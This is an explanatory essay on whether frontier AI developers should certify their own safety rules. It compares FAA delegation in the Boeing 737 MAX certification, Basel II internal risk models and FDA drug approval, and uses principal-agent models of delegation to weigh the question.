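# Self-certification where regulators lack expertise: what aviation, banking and drug approval suggest for AI developers' own safety rules

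## How regulators come to rely on the firms they regulate

Regulators who know less than the companies they oversee often let those companies do part of the regulating. In the United States, Boeing employees approve some of Boeing's work on the government's behalf. Banks in many countries estimate how risky their own loans are, and those estimates determine how much capital they must hold. The US drug regulator judges new medicines on trials that their makers run. The furthest-reaching arrangement of this kind is self-certification, in which a firm or its employees formally find that the firm's product or practice meets a safety requirement. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, raises a harder question. If only its developers understand it, should they write the rules against its catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or systems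 that escape human control?

In May 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wanted the leading AI companies to agree on limits among themselves before governments wrote any (Hetzner, 2023). Futurism quoted him as saying "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible." In December 2024 he sounded less sure, saying that "the technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions" (Fortune, 2024).

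Critics of the 2023 position mostly accept its point about developers' knowledge but object to their motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who had proposed slowing AI development and set out a plan for regulating the industry. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes both that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that their incentives do not match the public interest.

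US policy has so far favoured the developers. On September 29, 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a self-regulatory framework with independent audits and internal controls. California has gone further with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims.

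### Delegation, the expertise gap and capture

Delegation means that a regulator hands a regulatory task to someone else while keeping legal responsibility for it. For example, the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* section allows the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to let a "qualified private person" carry out the testing and inspection needed for a certificate and issue the certificate itself. The FAA can withdraw the delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. It can also reopen a private person's decision on its own initiative, and it must change or reverse a decision it finds unreasonable or unwarranted.

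The FAA cites this oversight when it says it has never let companies "self-certify their aircraft". But a company employee can make the formal finding that the company's product complies, which is self-certification in the ordinary sense. The FAA seems to use the term only for a company that no regulator oversees.

A firm can also self-certify without a regulator having delegated the task. An AI developer does this when it publishes a safety policy and then declares that its new model meets the policy, at least where no law covers the matter. A regulator can't take the task back in this case, because no regulator was responsible for it before.

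The expertise gap is the difference between what a firm and its regulator know about the firm's technology. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) mathematically models the extreme case, in which the firm has nearly all the knowledge of what different policies would do and the agency can learn only by watching the firm regulate itself.

Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than dependence on a firm, though people often infer capture from dependence. It means that the regulator has come to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set three tests for it. Whoever alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively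 enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Showing only that an industry benefits from a rule does not meet the third test. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still does better than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation, or with both the regulation and the agency replaced entirely.

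The intent test leaves out a kind of influence that matters a good deal where regulators lack expertise. An essay on the Federal Reserve in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that regulators can drift towards an industry's view just because they get their information from it, even without a revolving door or pressure from Congress. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, because the industry need not have pushed for it, though the public may be no better off. But regulators who cut the industry off would lose useful information. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, observes that firms produce such information when they try to sway regulators, and are willing to pay for it because they hope to succeed.

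### Four regulatory tasks

Regulation involves at least four tasks: writing the standard, producing the evidence, judging the evidence, and signing the approval. "Letting the industry regulate itself" can therefore mean several things. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides regulation into three broader tasks, which are setting standards, giving regulators visibility, and ensuring compliance. The four-task division is more useful for comparing industries, because a company may judge evidence in one industry and only supply it in another.

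In aviation, the FAA approves each new aircraft design (type certification) and, separately, each aircraft built (an airworthiness certificate). Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a unit inside the manufacturer does some of this work for the FAA.

Basel II is an international accord on bank capital, which a committee of central banks and bank supervisors published in 2004. Under its internal ratings-based approach (IRB), a bank estimates each borrower's probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year, and enters it into the committee's formula. A lower estimate generally means the bank must hold less capital.

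In drug approval, the sponsor is the company that pays for a drug's trials and applies for permission to sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets requirements for the trials, reviews the results with its own staff and decides whether to approve the drug.

The nearest equivalent to a standard in frontier AI is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards.

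| Task | US aircraft certification | Basel II (IRB) | US drug approval | Frontier AI in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | FAA | Basel Committee and national regulators | Congress and FDA | Developers at first; California now requires a framework but leaves them much of its content |
| Producing the evidence | Manufacturer | Bank | Sponsor | Developer, sometimes with outside testers |
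| Judging the evidence | FAA staff, or company employees acting for the FAA | Supervisor judges the model; bank judges each borrower | FDA | Mostly the developer |
| Signing the approval | FAA for the design; company employees may sign for single aircraft | Supervisor, for use of the model | FDA | Developer; the federal role is in dispute |

The main difference is who wrote the standard. In aviation, banking and medicine, public bodies wrote it and firms did some of the remaining work, whereas AI developers at first wrote the standard too. The *General requirements* section of the U.S. Code requires the FAA itself to set minimum standards for the design, materials, construction and performance of aircraft, while the agency's power to delegate covers testing, inspection and certificates. This difference affects what a third-party auditor, independent of both the firm and the regulator, can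 establish. In aviation, the auditor can compare an aircraft with a rule that the manufacturer did not choose. An auditor who works only from an AI developer's own framework can establish that the developer followed it, but a lax framework would pass as easily as a strict one.

The contrast is a matter of degree, though, because a public standard can be so general that firms decide most of what it requires. Schuett and colleagues compare a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed". Policymakers decide in advance what counts as complying with the speed limit, whereas the instruction leaves each driver to decide and the authorities to argue about it afterwards. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is like the instruction. Schuett and colleagues still recommend starting with such principles, provided that regulators and third parties closely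 monitor how developers apply them and that governments urgently build their own capacity. They expect the rules to become more specific over time.

Their recommendation rests on the stated assumption that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to set detailed rules. That may well be right early on, when nobody knows what the detailed rules should be. But a regulator who cannot specify a good safety test still needs knowledge to recognise one when a company presents it.

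The bottom-right cell of the table is unsettled. Just Security notes that a US executive order of June 2026 proposed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and expressly created no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework the administration then drew up but declined to publish is voluntary in name only. If that is correct, the government has taken on part of the fourth task and left much of the first to the companies, which is nearly the reverse of the aviation arrangement.

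### Three shortages that go by one name

A regulator said to "lack expertise" may have too few staff, staff who know too little, or staff who cannot see the data, and each problem needs a different remedy.

The FAA says it delegates because it "doesn't have the resources" to keep up with an expanding industry. It gives routine certification tasks to designees (private people or organisations who act for it) and saves its own staff for safety-critical questions and new technology. Its Aircraft Certification Service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to cover nearly all US civil aviation products. The agency may know how to do the work but lack the staff time, which is not strictly an expertise gap. Money for hiring fixes this kind of shortage, and so does delegation, provided the agency keeps enough people to supervise.

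A regulator can have enough staff and still lack expertise. The US Congress treated these as separate problems in December 2020, when it rewrote parts of aviation law after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The Act authorised $27 million a year for fiscal years 2021 to 2023 to recruit and retain technical staff. It also ordered a review of whether the FAA's existing staff, including executives, had the expertise to understand the safety implications of new technologies. Hiring more inspectors with the same training would not provide missing expertise. A regulator needs specialists in the new field, which usually means paying close to industry salaries or running its own training and research.

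The same Act restricted delegation where the knowledge problem is most serious. For a design feature whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, the FAA may not delegate the finding of compliance until it has itself reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human factors, roughly how pilots will behave. Routine tasks are exempt. In principle, then, companies handle what is already well understood and the regulator keeps what is new. Schmidt argues the opposite for AI, that companies should set the limits because the technology is new and outsiders do not understand it. Anyone who cites the FAA as a precedent for AI self-regulation has to account for this difference.

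The third shortage is data. A developer sees its internal test results, near misses and unreleased models, and even a skilled regulator cannot judge what it has never seen. Schmidt's claim that outsiders cannot understand what is possible probably conflates this shortage with a lack of knowledge, since part of what insiders know comes from their access to the systems. Legal powers help more with this shortage than with the others. Anderljung and colleagues list disclosure regimes, monitoring and whistleblower protections. These are cheap compared with recruiting many scientists, but they do little for an agency with nobody who can interpret the information it receives.

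### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have studied aviation, banking and drug approval mainly through different kinds of evidence, which they can use to answer different questions. The richest evidence comes from accident investigations for aircraft, loan records for banks, and comparisons between trials for medicines. Researchers have also run field experiments in other industries.

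An accident investigation can trace a crash back to a design decision and the finding that the design complied. Investigators interview engineers and read internal messages, so they can often establish who knew what, and when. This gets them closer to a cause than any statistical study. But they investigate only failures. If company employees make 90 percent of all compliance findings and are as reliable as government staff, they will also make about 90 percent of the mistaken findings. An investigator who reads only those cases will see self-certification in most of them, even though it adds no risk. To learn whether self-certification raises the risk, one also needs to examine the findings that turned out well. Carpenter and Moss make a related complaint that, after the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, commentators concluded that regulators had been captured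 from stories that fitted the events but had little solid evidence behind them.

Statistical comparisons include the ordinary cases that investigations leave out. With data on thousands of loans, a researcher can compare a bank's own risk estimates with the losses that followed, or with estimates from someone who had no stake in them, and measure the bank's average bias. Interpreting that bias is harder. Carpenter and Moss discuss the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large firms stopped pressing for changes to a US workplace rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the general difficulty of changing American law, or broad public support could each explain why a rule stays in place.

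Averages also reveal little about disasters, because disasters are rare. If *n* independent trials produce no catastrophe, the risk per trial could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Six developers who operate for five years without a catastrophe supply 30 developer-years. Even on the generous assumption that those years are independent and equally risky, this record is compatible with a yearly risk of nearly 10 percent per developer. Bank regulators can learn from thousands of defaults, but nobody will have a comparable sample of AI catastrophes.

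Experiments are the best way to establish whether a rule causes an outcome. If a researcher randomly chooses which firms work under a rule, a difference between the two groups larger than chance would produce comes from the rule and not from the kind of firm that prefers it. But such an experiment covers only one industry in one place, and its outcome must be measurable within a few years. It does not show whether the effect would carry over to AI laboratories.

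The record on AI developers' own rules is younger and consists mostly of published policies and incident reports. It is easy to read too much into such documents. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission because it would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one interested observer expected. Similarly, a safety framework is evidence of what a developer said it would do, and other records are needed to establish what it did.

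## Theory: when it pays to delegate to a better-informed party with other aims

Economists treat the regulator's choice as a principal-agent problem. The principal (the regulator) has the right to decide, but the agent (the firm) knows more and has different aims. Bengt Holmström, in *On the Theory of Delegation*, asked how much to delegate rather than whether to. In this kind of model, the principal can't pay the agent to choose well, but can announce a set of permitted decisions and let the agent pick one. Permitting every decision is full delegation, and permitting only one is a fixed rule. Most regulation falls between the two, with limits such as a minimum or a maximum. Alonso and Matouschek, in *Optimal Delegation* (2008), showed that a simple range of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' aims are close enough.

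### A worked example

Suppose a firm must choose how much caution to take with a product, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best level for the public, *x*, depends on facts that only the firm knows. The regulator considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the firm chooses level *y*, the public loses (*y* − *x*)², so large errors do much more harm than small ones, and too much caution is as bad as too little. The firm prefers less caution, *x* − *b*, where *b* is a fixed positive amount that the regulator knows.

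A regulator who decides alone does best by choosing 1/2 every time. The average loss is then the variance of *x*, 1/12 or about 0.083. A firm that decides freely misses the right level by *b* every time, so the loss is *b*². With *b* = 0.2 that is 0.040, less than half the regulator's loss. Full delegation beats the regulator's guess when *b* is below about 0.29.

Now suppose the regulator sets a minimum level of caution equal to *b* and leaves everything above it to the firm.

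- When *x* is above 2*b*, the firm's favourite level is above the floor, so the firm chooses *x* − *b* as before and the public loses *b*². This happens in a share 1 − 2*b* of cases and adds *b*² − 2*b*³ to the average loss.
- When *x* is below 2*b*, the firm would like to go below the floor and has to stop at *b*. The public loses (*x* − *b*)², which adds (2/3)*b*³ when integrated from 0 to 2*b*.

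The total is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. When *b* = 0.2, this is about 0.029, roughly 27 percent less than under full delegation, even though the regulator has learned nothing about *x*. The floor works because it binds only when *x* is between 0 and 2*b*. In those cases the right level is *b* on average, so the floor replaces a choice that was always too low with one that is right on average.

The regulator doesn't need to know the firm's bias exactly either. For a floor at any level *f* up to 1 − *b*, the average loss is (*f*³ + *b*³)/3 + *b*²(1 − *f* − *b*). This is smallest at *f* = *b* and rises to *b*², the loss with no floor, at *f* = 2*b*. With *b* = 0.2, any floor from 0 up to 0.4 does better than no floor. Above 0.4, the floor forces so much needless caution that the public would be better off without it.

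The table gives the average loss for several values of *b*. Its third column gives the loss when the regulator asks the firm for advice and then decides.

| Firm's bias *b* | Regulator decides alone | Regulator decides on the firm's advice | Firm decides freely | Firm decides above a floor of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
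| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, studied the reverse of the example, where the expert wants a higher level than the decision-maker and the limit is a cap. They proved that no rule, even one that partly randomises the decision, does better than this kind of limit. Once *b* passes 1/2, the best rule is a fixed decision that ignores the expert's report.

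### Why advice is a poor substitute

The example assumes that the regulator leaves the firm's choice alone, which takes some restraint. A regulator who sees the firm choose 0.5 and knows that *b* is 0.2 can work out that the right level is 0.7, and will want to correct the choice. But if the firm expects that correction, its choice becomes only a recommendation, and it will choose differently.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an expert with an interest in the result can credibly convey. The expert in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in, and the advice is more informative when the two sides' aims are closer. Suppose the danger *x* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the firm wants the regulator to respond as if it were lower by *b*. If *b* = 0.2, the most the firm can credibly convey is whether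 *x* is above or below 0.9, and the regulator responds with 0.95 or 0.45. A firm at exactly 0.9 would like 0.7, halfway between those responses, so it has no reason to lie about which side it is on. Nine times out of ten, then, the regulator learns only that *x* is below 0.9. If *b* is 1/4 or more, the regulator learns nothing.

Dessein (2002) concluded in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal does better to delegate a decision than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, because an agent who fears a veto distorts the proposal to get it approved. This counts against the view that delegation is safe as long as the regulator can always take the decision back, as the FAA can.

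Issuing a certificate is also a yes-or-no decision, and the case for delegating such decisions is weaker. *Accept or reject* models an agent who recommends a project to a principal. If the principal has no independent information, following the agent's advice leads to the same outcome as delegating the decision, and a more biased agent gets more bad projects accepted. An agency therefore gains little by keeping the fourth regulatory task, signing the approval, if the people who sign cannot judge the evidence.

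All these results concern unverifiable claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this case with models in which information is verifiable, so the agent can withhold it but not lie. A regulator that can check the firm's reports does better than the table's advice column suggests, even if it doesn't know enough to choose the level of caution.

Most of these models also take the firm's knowledge as given, whereas real firms choose what to investigate. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert decide what to learn. An expert with full authority finds out which action suits their own interests best and takes it. An expert who must persuade someone else may, under some conditions, gather information that is equally useful to both, in which case advice beats delegation. Ball and Gao (2024) keep delegation but restrict the permitted decisions, and find that a cap limits the agent's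 bias, while a gap can push the agent to investigate by making ignorance less attractive.

### Formal authority, real authority and lost knowledge

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over the decision. A principal who knows too little approves whatever the agent proposes, for fear of picking something worse. The agent then has real authority, even if the principal keeps the legal right to decide. Aghion and Tirole show that this is more likely when the principal supervises too many agents or has to decide quickly.

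They also show why a principal who delegates learns less. Let *B* be what the principal gains from the project she likes best, α the fraction of *B* that she gets on average from the agent's favourite, and *e* the probability that the agent finds out which project is which. If she keeps the decision, learning the facts herself is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her. If she delegates, her knowledge matters only when the agent has found nothing, so it is worth (1 − *e*)*B*. With *e* = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the value of learning drops from 0.6*B* to 0.2*B*, so she will study the matter less. The agent will study it more because nobody can now overrule him, and this is the main benefit of delegating.

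Aghion and Tirole's model covers a single decision, but the effect can build up over time if regulators learn partly by doing the work. In the example with *b* = 0.2, suppose the regulator must either keep the whole task or delegate it above a floor. A regulator who finds the right level 70 percent of the time, and otherwise guesses 1/2, loses 0.025 on average, compared with 0.029 from delegating, so it should keep the task. If it delegates anyway, perhaps to save money, and its success rate falls to 40 percent through lack of practice, it would lose 0.050 on average by taking the task back. Delegation is then the better choice, but only because the regulator delegated earlier. Someone who compared the two sides' expertise only at that point would support the arrangement without seeing that it began as a mistake.

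A principal can take a middle course between approving everything and overruling agents whenever she disagrees. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a principal who deals with many agents can build a reputation for stepping in only when a proposal would do real damage, which keeps agents willing to investigate. But she still needs to recognise which proposals would do such damage.

### Harm to outsiders and rare catastrophes

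The firm's bias *b* depends largely on who pays for accidents. Suppose that caution costs the firm 2*my*, where *m* measures how expensive caution is, and that accidents cause harm of (*x* + *m* − *y*)² for levels of caution up to *x* + *m*. The sum of the two is smallest at *y* = *x*, as the example requires. A firm that pays for all its caution but bears only a share *s* of the harm will choose *y* = *x* − *b*, where *b* = *m*(1 − *s*)/*s*. If *m* = 0.1, the bias is 0.1 for a firm that bears half the harm, 0.2 at a third, and 0.5 at a sixth, where a fixed rule does as well as any use of the firm's knowledge. Aghion and Tirole similarly expect a company's headquarters to keep decisions that affect other divisions or the whole firm, because a division manager's favourite choice is then likely to be poor for everyone else.

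Even very unlikely catastrophes change the calculation. Add to the example a hidden hazard that is present in one decision in a thousand, whatever *x* is, and that causes a loss of 100 if caution is below 0.2. Suppose the firm ignores it because others would bear the loss. With *b* = 0.2, a firm that decides freely goes below 0.2 in 40 percent of cases, so the hazard adds 0.001 × 0.4 × 100 = 0.040 to the average loss and doubles it. A floor at 0.2 prevents this added loss. Experience would hardly reveal the difference, since a hundred free decisions would have a 96 percent chance of passing without a catastrophe. But if the hazard struck at any level of caution below 0.6, a floor at 0.2 would do little about it, and the regulator would need some knowledge of the danger to do better.

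Aghion and Tirole mention very bad outcomes of this kind as a reason to rule out full delegation. They also note that if the agent's information is verifiable, a principal who knows nothing can still refuse every proposal until the agent discloses enough to exclude the disastrous one. This puts the burden of proof on the firm, but it doesn't work when not even the firm has such evidence.

Uncertainty by itself is an argument for giving firms more room. Laussel and Long (2019) find that voters should restrict a better-informed politician with both a floor and a cap, and that the range between them should widen as uncertainty about the state of the world grows. Aghion and Tirole likewise expect principals to delegate innovative decisions, where they have built up little expertise. Schmidt's case for letting AI companies set the limits therefore has some support in theory. But Aghion and Tirole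 also expect delegation when the decision matters little to the principal and when she can trust the agent. Catastrophic AI risk is novel, but it matters a great deal to regulators, and much of the critics' dispute is over whether AI companies can be trusted.

### Coarse rules and sophisticated ones

An inspector can check a floor without knowing *x*, a practical advantage that the example leaves out. Glaeser and Shleifer, in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001), use such differences in enforcement costs to explain why governments so often ban or limit an activity when economists would rather tax it. One of their examples is the ban on Sunday liquor sales. A tax on Sunday sales would be more efficient, because people who badly wanted a drink could pay extra. But shops could record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to go through the books to catch them, whereas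 any passer-by can see that a shop is open.

In the model, an inspector gains *A* from convicting a violator, and proving any violation costs *c*. Spotting a breach of a ban is free, while discovering an unpaid tax costs a further *K*. If *A* is greater than *c* + *K*, the government can enforce the tax, which is the better instrument. If *A* lies between *c* and *c* + *K*, inspectors will enforce only the ban. The ban also stops some worthwhile activity, but it is still better than an uncollected tax if the activity would do more harm than good when left unchecked. If *A* is below *c*, neither rule works. Bigger rewards can raise *A*, but they encourage inspectors to bring false cases.

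One weakness of crude rules is that firms look for ways around them. Glaeser and Shleifer mention Mexican banks that got around limits on foreign borrowing through elaborate swap contracts, but don't think this favours sophisticated rules, which may be even easier to evade where enforcement is poor.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) applies the argument to banks. Before Basel II, regulators put loans into broad categories with a flat capital charge for each. The internal ratings-based approach should distort lending less if banks estimate risk honestly. But many banks run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, so *K* is very large. Regulators can also combine the two kinds of rule, as the Basel Committee later did by adding an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can lower its total capital requirement.

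### Self-regulation with the law behind it

Legal scholars reached similar designs because criminal law was failing to control corporations. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), Braithwaite proposed that the government require each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. An agency would approve the rules or send them back as too lax. The company's own compliance staff would do most of the monitoring, and breaking the approved rules would be an offence. AI developers also write their own rules, but under a voluntary framework the state neither approves the rules nor punishes breaches.

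Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), expanded the proposal and made it part of a wider theory of enforcement. In their enforcement pyramid, regulators begin with mild measures and move up through civil penalties to criminal penalties and the loss of a licence. According to *Brief book review: Responsive Regulation* (2020), the mild measures can be expected to work only if the regulator is able and willing to use the severe ones. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried about regulatory capture, so they proposed tripartism, which gives citizens' associations a formal role alongside the regulator and the firm. Even with severe penalties and tripartism, the regulator needs expertise, because an agency that must approve a different set of rules for every company has to understand each company well enough to notice what its rules leave out.

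Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort regulation by the stage at which it intervenes. Rules can prescribe what a firm does (installing a particular filter, say), what results it achieves (keeping emissions below a limit), or how it plans. Management-based regulation, the third type, requires the firm to identify its hazards, decide how to control them, and monitor and correct its own performance, using methods it chooses.

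In US meat processing, one of their cases, firms write much of the standard and the government measures the result independently. Inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has required each plant to map its production process, identify where it can control contamination, set a limit for each of those points, and record whether it meets them. The department doesn't approve the plans in advance, but its inspectors can read the records and take their own samples. A plant breaks the rules if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated meat.

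Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach can be effective when firms differ a great deal from one another and regulators find it relatively difficult to monitor results. Frontier AI arguably meets both conditions, but the second also creates a problem, since a regulator who cannot measure results will struggle to tell whether the plans are working. Their chemical safety example is closer to AI than their meat example, because inspectors cannot sample for a disaster that has not happened. After a 1984 accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, US regulators looked for new ways to prevent chemical accidents, and from 1992 they required firms that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong.

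The approach also requires the government to keep an active role. Coglianese and Lazer argue that it involves regulators more deeply in firms' operations than other kinds of rule do, because regulators must intervene at several stages and good management is hard to define. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubt that such methods produce results large or reliable enough to be the main way of protecting the environment.

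### Predictions that evidence can test

Bias in a firm's findings does not by itself show that delegation was a mistake. In the example with *b* = 0.2, the firm's choice is always too low, but the average loss is only 0.040, compared with 0.083 when the regulator fixes the choice at 1/2, which is right on average. Showing that delegation did harm requires comparing it with what the regulator would have done instead. The theory does predict where bias should appear and what should reduce it.

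A firm's findings are likely to err further in its own favour when it gains more from the error. The clearest test is to compare how firms with different amounts at stake judge the same thing. If the firms differed only in honesty or skill, those with more at stake would not lean further in their own favour.

Firms' decisions should also be more biased when firms have more discretion. In the example, the firm falls short of the right level by 0.2 on average when it decides freely, and by 0.12 when it faces a floor of 0.2. Many firms should choose exactly the floor, as the firm in the example does 40 percent of the time. Investigators can look for this clustering even when they cannot observe the right level.

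Regulators with too much to review or too little time are likely to overrule firms less often, even if the proposals are no better. A low rejection rate could therefore mean either that firms propose only sound designs or that nobody is in a position to object.

Outside checks should reduce bias, at least when everyone knows beforehand what counts as a violation. Aghion and Tirole point out that closer monitoring then clearly improves behaviour, as with taxpayers. But when the agent's job is to discover what ought to be done, they expect closer monitoring to discourage that work, because an agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into it. Checks on whether a firm followed a written standard should therefore work better than checks on a firm that is still working out which dangers to look for.

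## Accident investigations: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia on October 29, 2018 and one in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, new flight control software pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. The FAA had certified the design in March 2017, after delegating most of the certification work, including approval of that software, to a unit of Boeing employees. The official bodies that later reviewed the records largely agree on the events, but not on how far delegation was to blame.

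### How Boeing employees approve a Boeing design

A manufacturer that applies for a type certificate must show that its design meets the FAA's rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The FAA can delegate that finding. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on a certification plan, which sets out the rules that apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. The FAA then chooses which plans to delegate. The 737 MAX had 93 plans, of which the FAA at first kept 58 and delegated 35, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) by the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. The US transportation secretary appointed the committee's five experts after the crashes.

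Authorised representatives in Boeing's ODA unit do the delegated work. Boeing employs and pays them, but they make findings on the FAA's behalf. They decide whether the tests and analyses show compliance for delegated plans, while FAA engineers supervise the unit as a whole and make the decisions on plans the FAA has kept. The FAA can delegate more plans or take some back during a project, and on the MAX it delegated more as it grew more confident in the design and in Boeing's risk analyses. By 2016 Boeing's unit had 87 percent of the certification work, including the plans that covered the new software, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

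In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers. The office had to supervise Boeing's unit and also decide the matters the FAA had not delegated to Boeing, with two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes. Some of those staff were new engineers with little experience of airworthiness work.

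Boeing's procedures also made it awkward for representatives to consult the FAA. A representative with a question had to try to settle it inside the unit first. Representatives could contact the FAA directly only to clarify a technical point about a documented method of compliance, and they then had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

The MAX needed only an amendment to the certificate that the 737 had held since 1967. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer seeking an amendment must show compliance for whatever it has changed and whatever the changes affect. Boeing had not changed the sensors that later failed, and the new software did not affect them, so they fell outside the rule even though they affected the software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change". The experts whom the Special Committee interviewed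 all said that applying for a new certificate would not have made the aircraft safer, though the committee also wanted closer study of how changed parts interact with the rest of the aircraft.

### MCAS and the hazard classes

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, and that Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with the older models. When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small adjustable wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and it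 could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

Before certification, a manufacturer lists the ways each system can fail and classifies each failure by how severe its effects would be. Each class has a maximum failure rate. The limits on the commonly used scale are roughly as follows.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
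| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a clearly smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, possibly with a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

A failure's class determines how much analysis the manufacturer must do, from no numerical analysis for a minor failure to the most thorough analysis for a catastrophic one. The design must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. If Boeing had classed a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general made this connection in 2020, writing that Boeing had not assessed the risks as catastrophic and "thus" designed MCAS to use a single sensor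 (quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*).

Boeing treated a false activation of the system as hazardous in some unusual flight conditions, which meant a limit of once in 10 million flight hours. It met this limit partly by counting how rarely an aircraft would be in those conditions, which it put at 1 in 1,000. The system could then fail as often as once in 10,000 flight hours, because 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 is 1 in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

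The choice of class also depended on Boeing's assumption that a pilot would notice a malfunction within one second and respond within three more. MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, at 0.27 degrees a second, and Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome that. After eight seconds, the movement would exceed 2 degrees.

Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, identifies at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 that mention the result. At least four authorised representatives knew of it. The staff found no evidence that anyone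 told the FAA, and Boeing replied that it had no obligation to share those documents.

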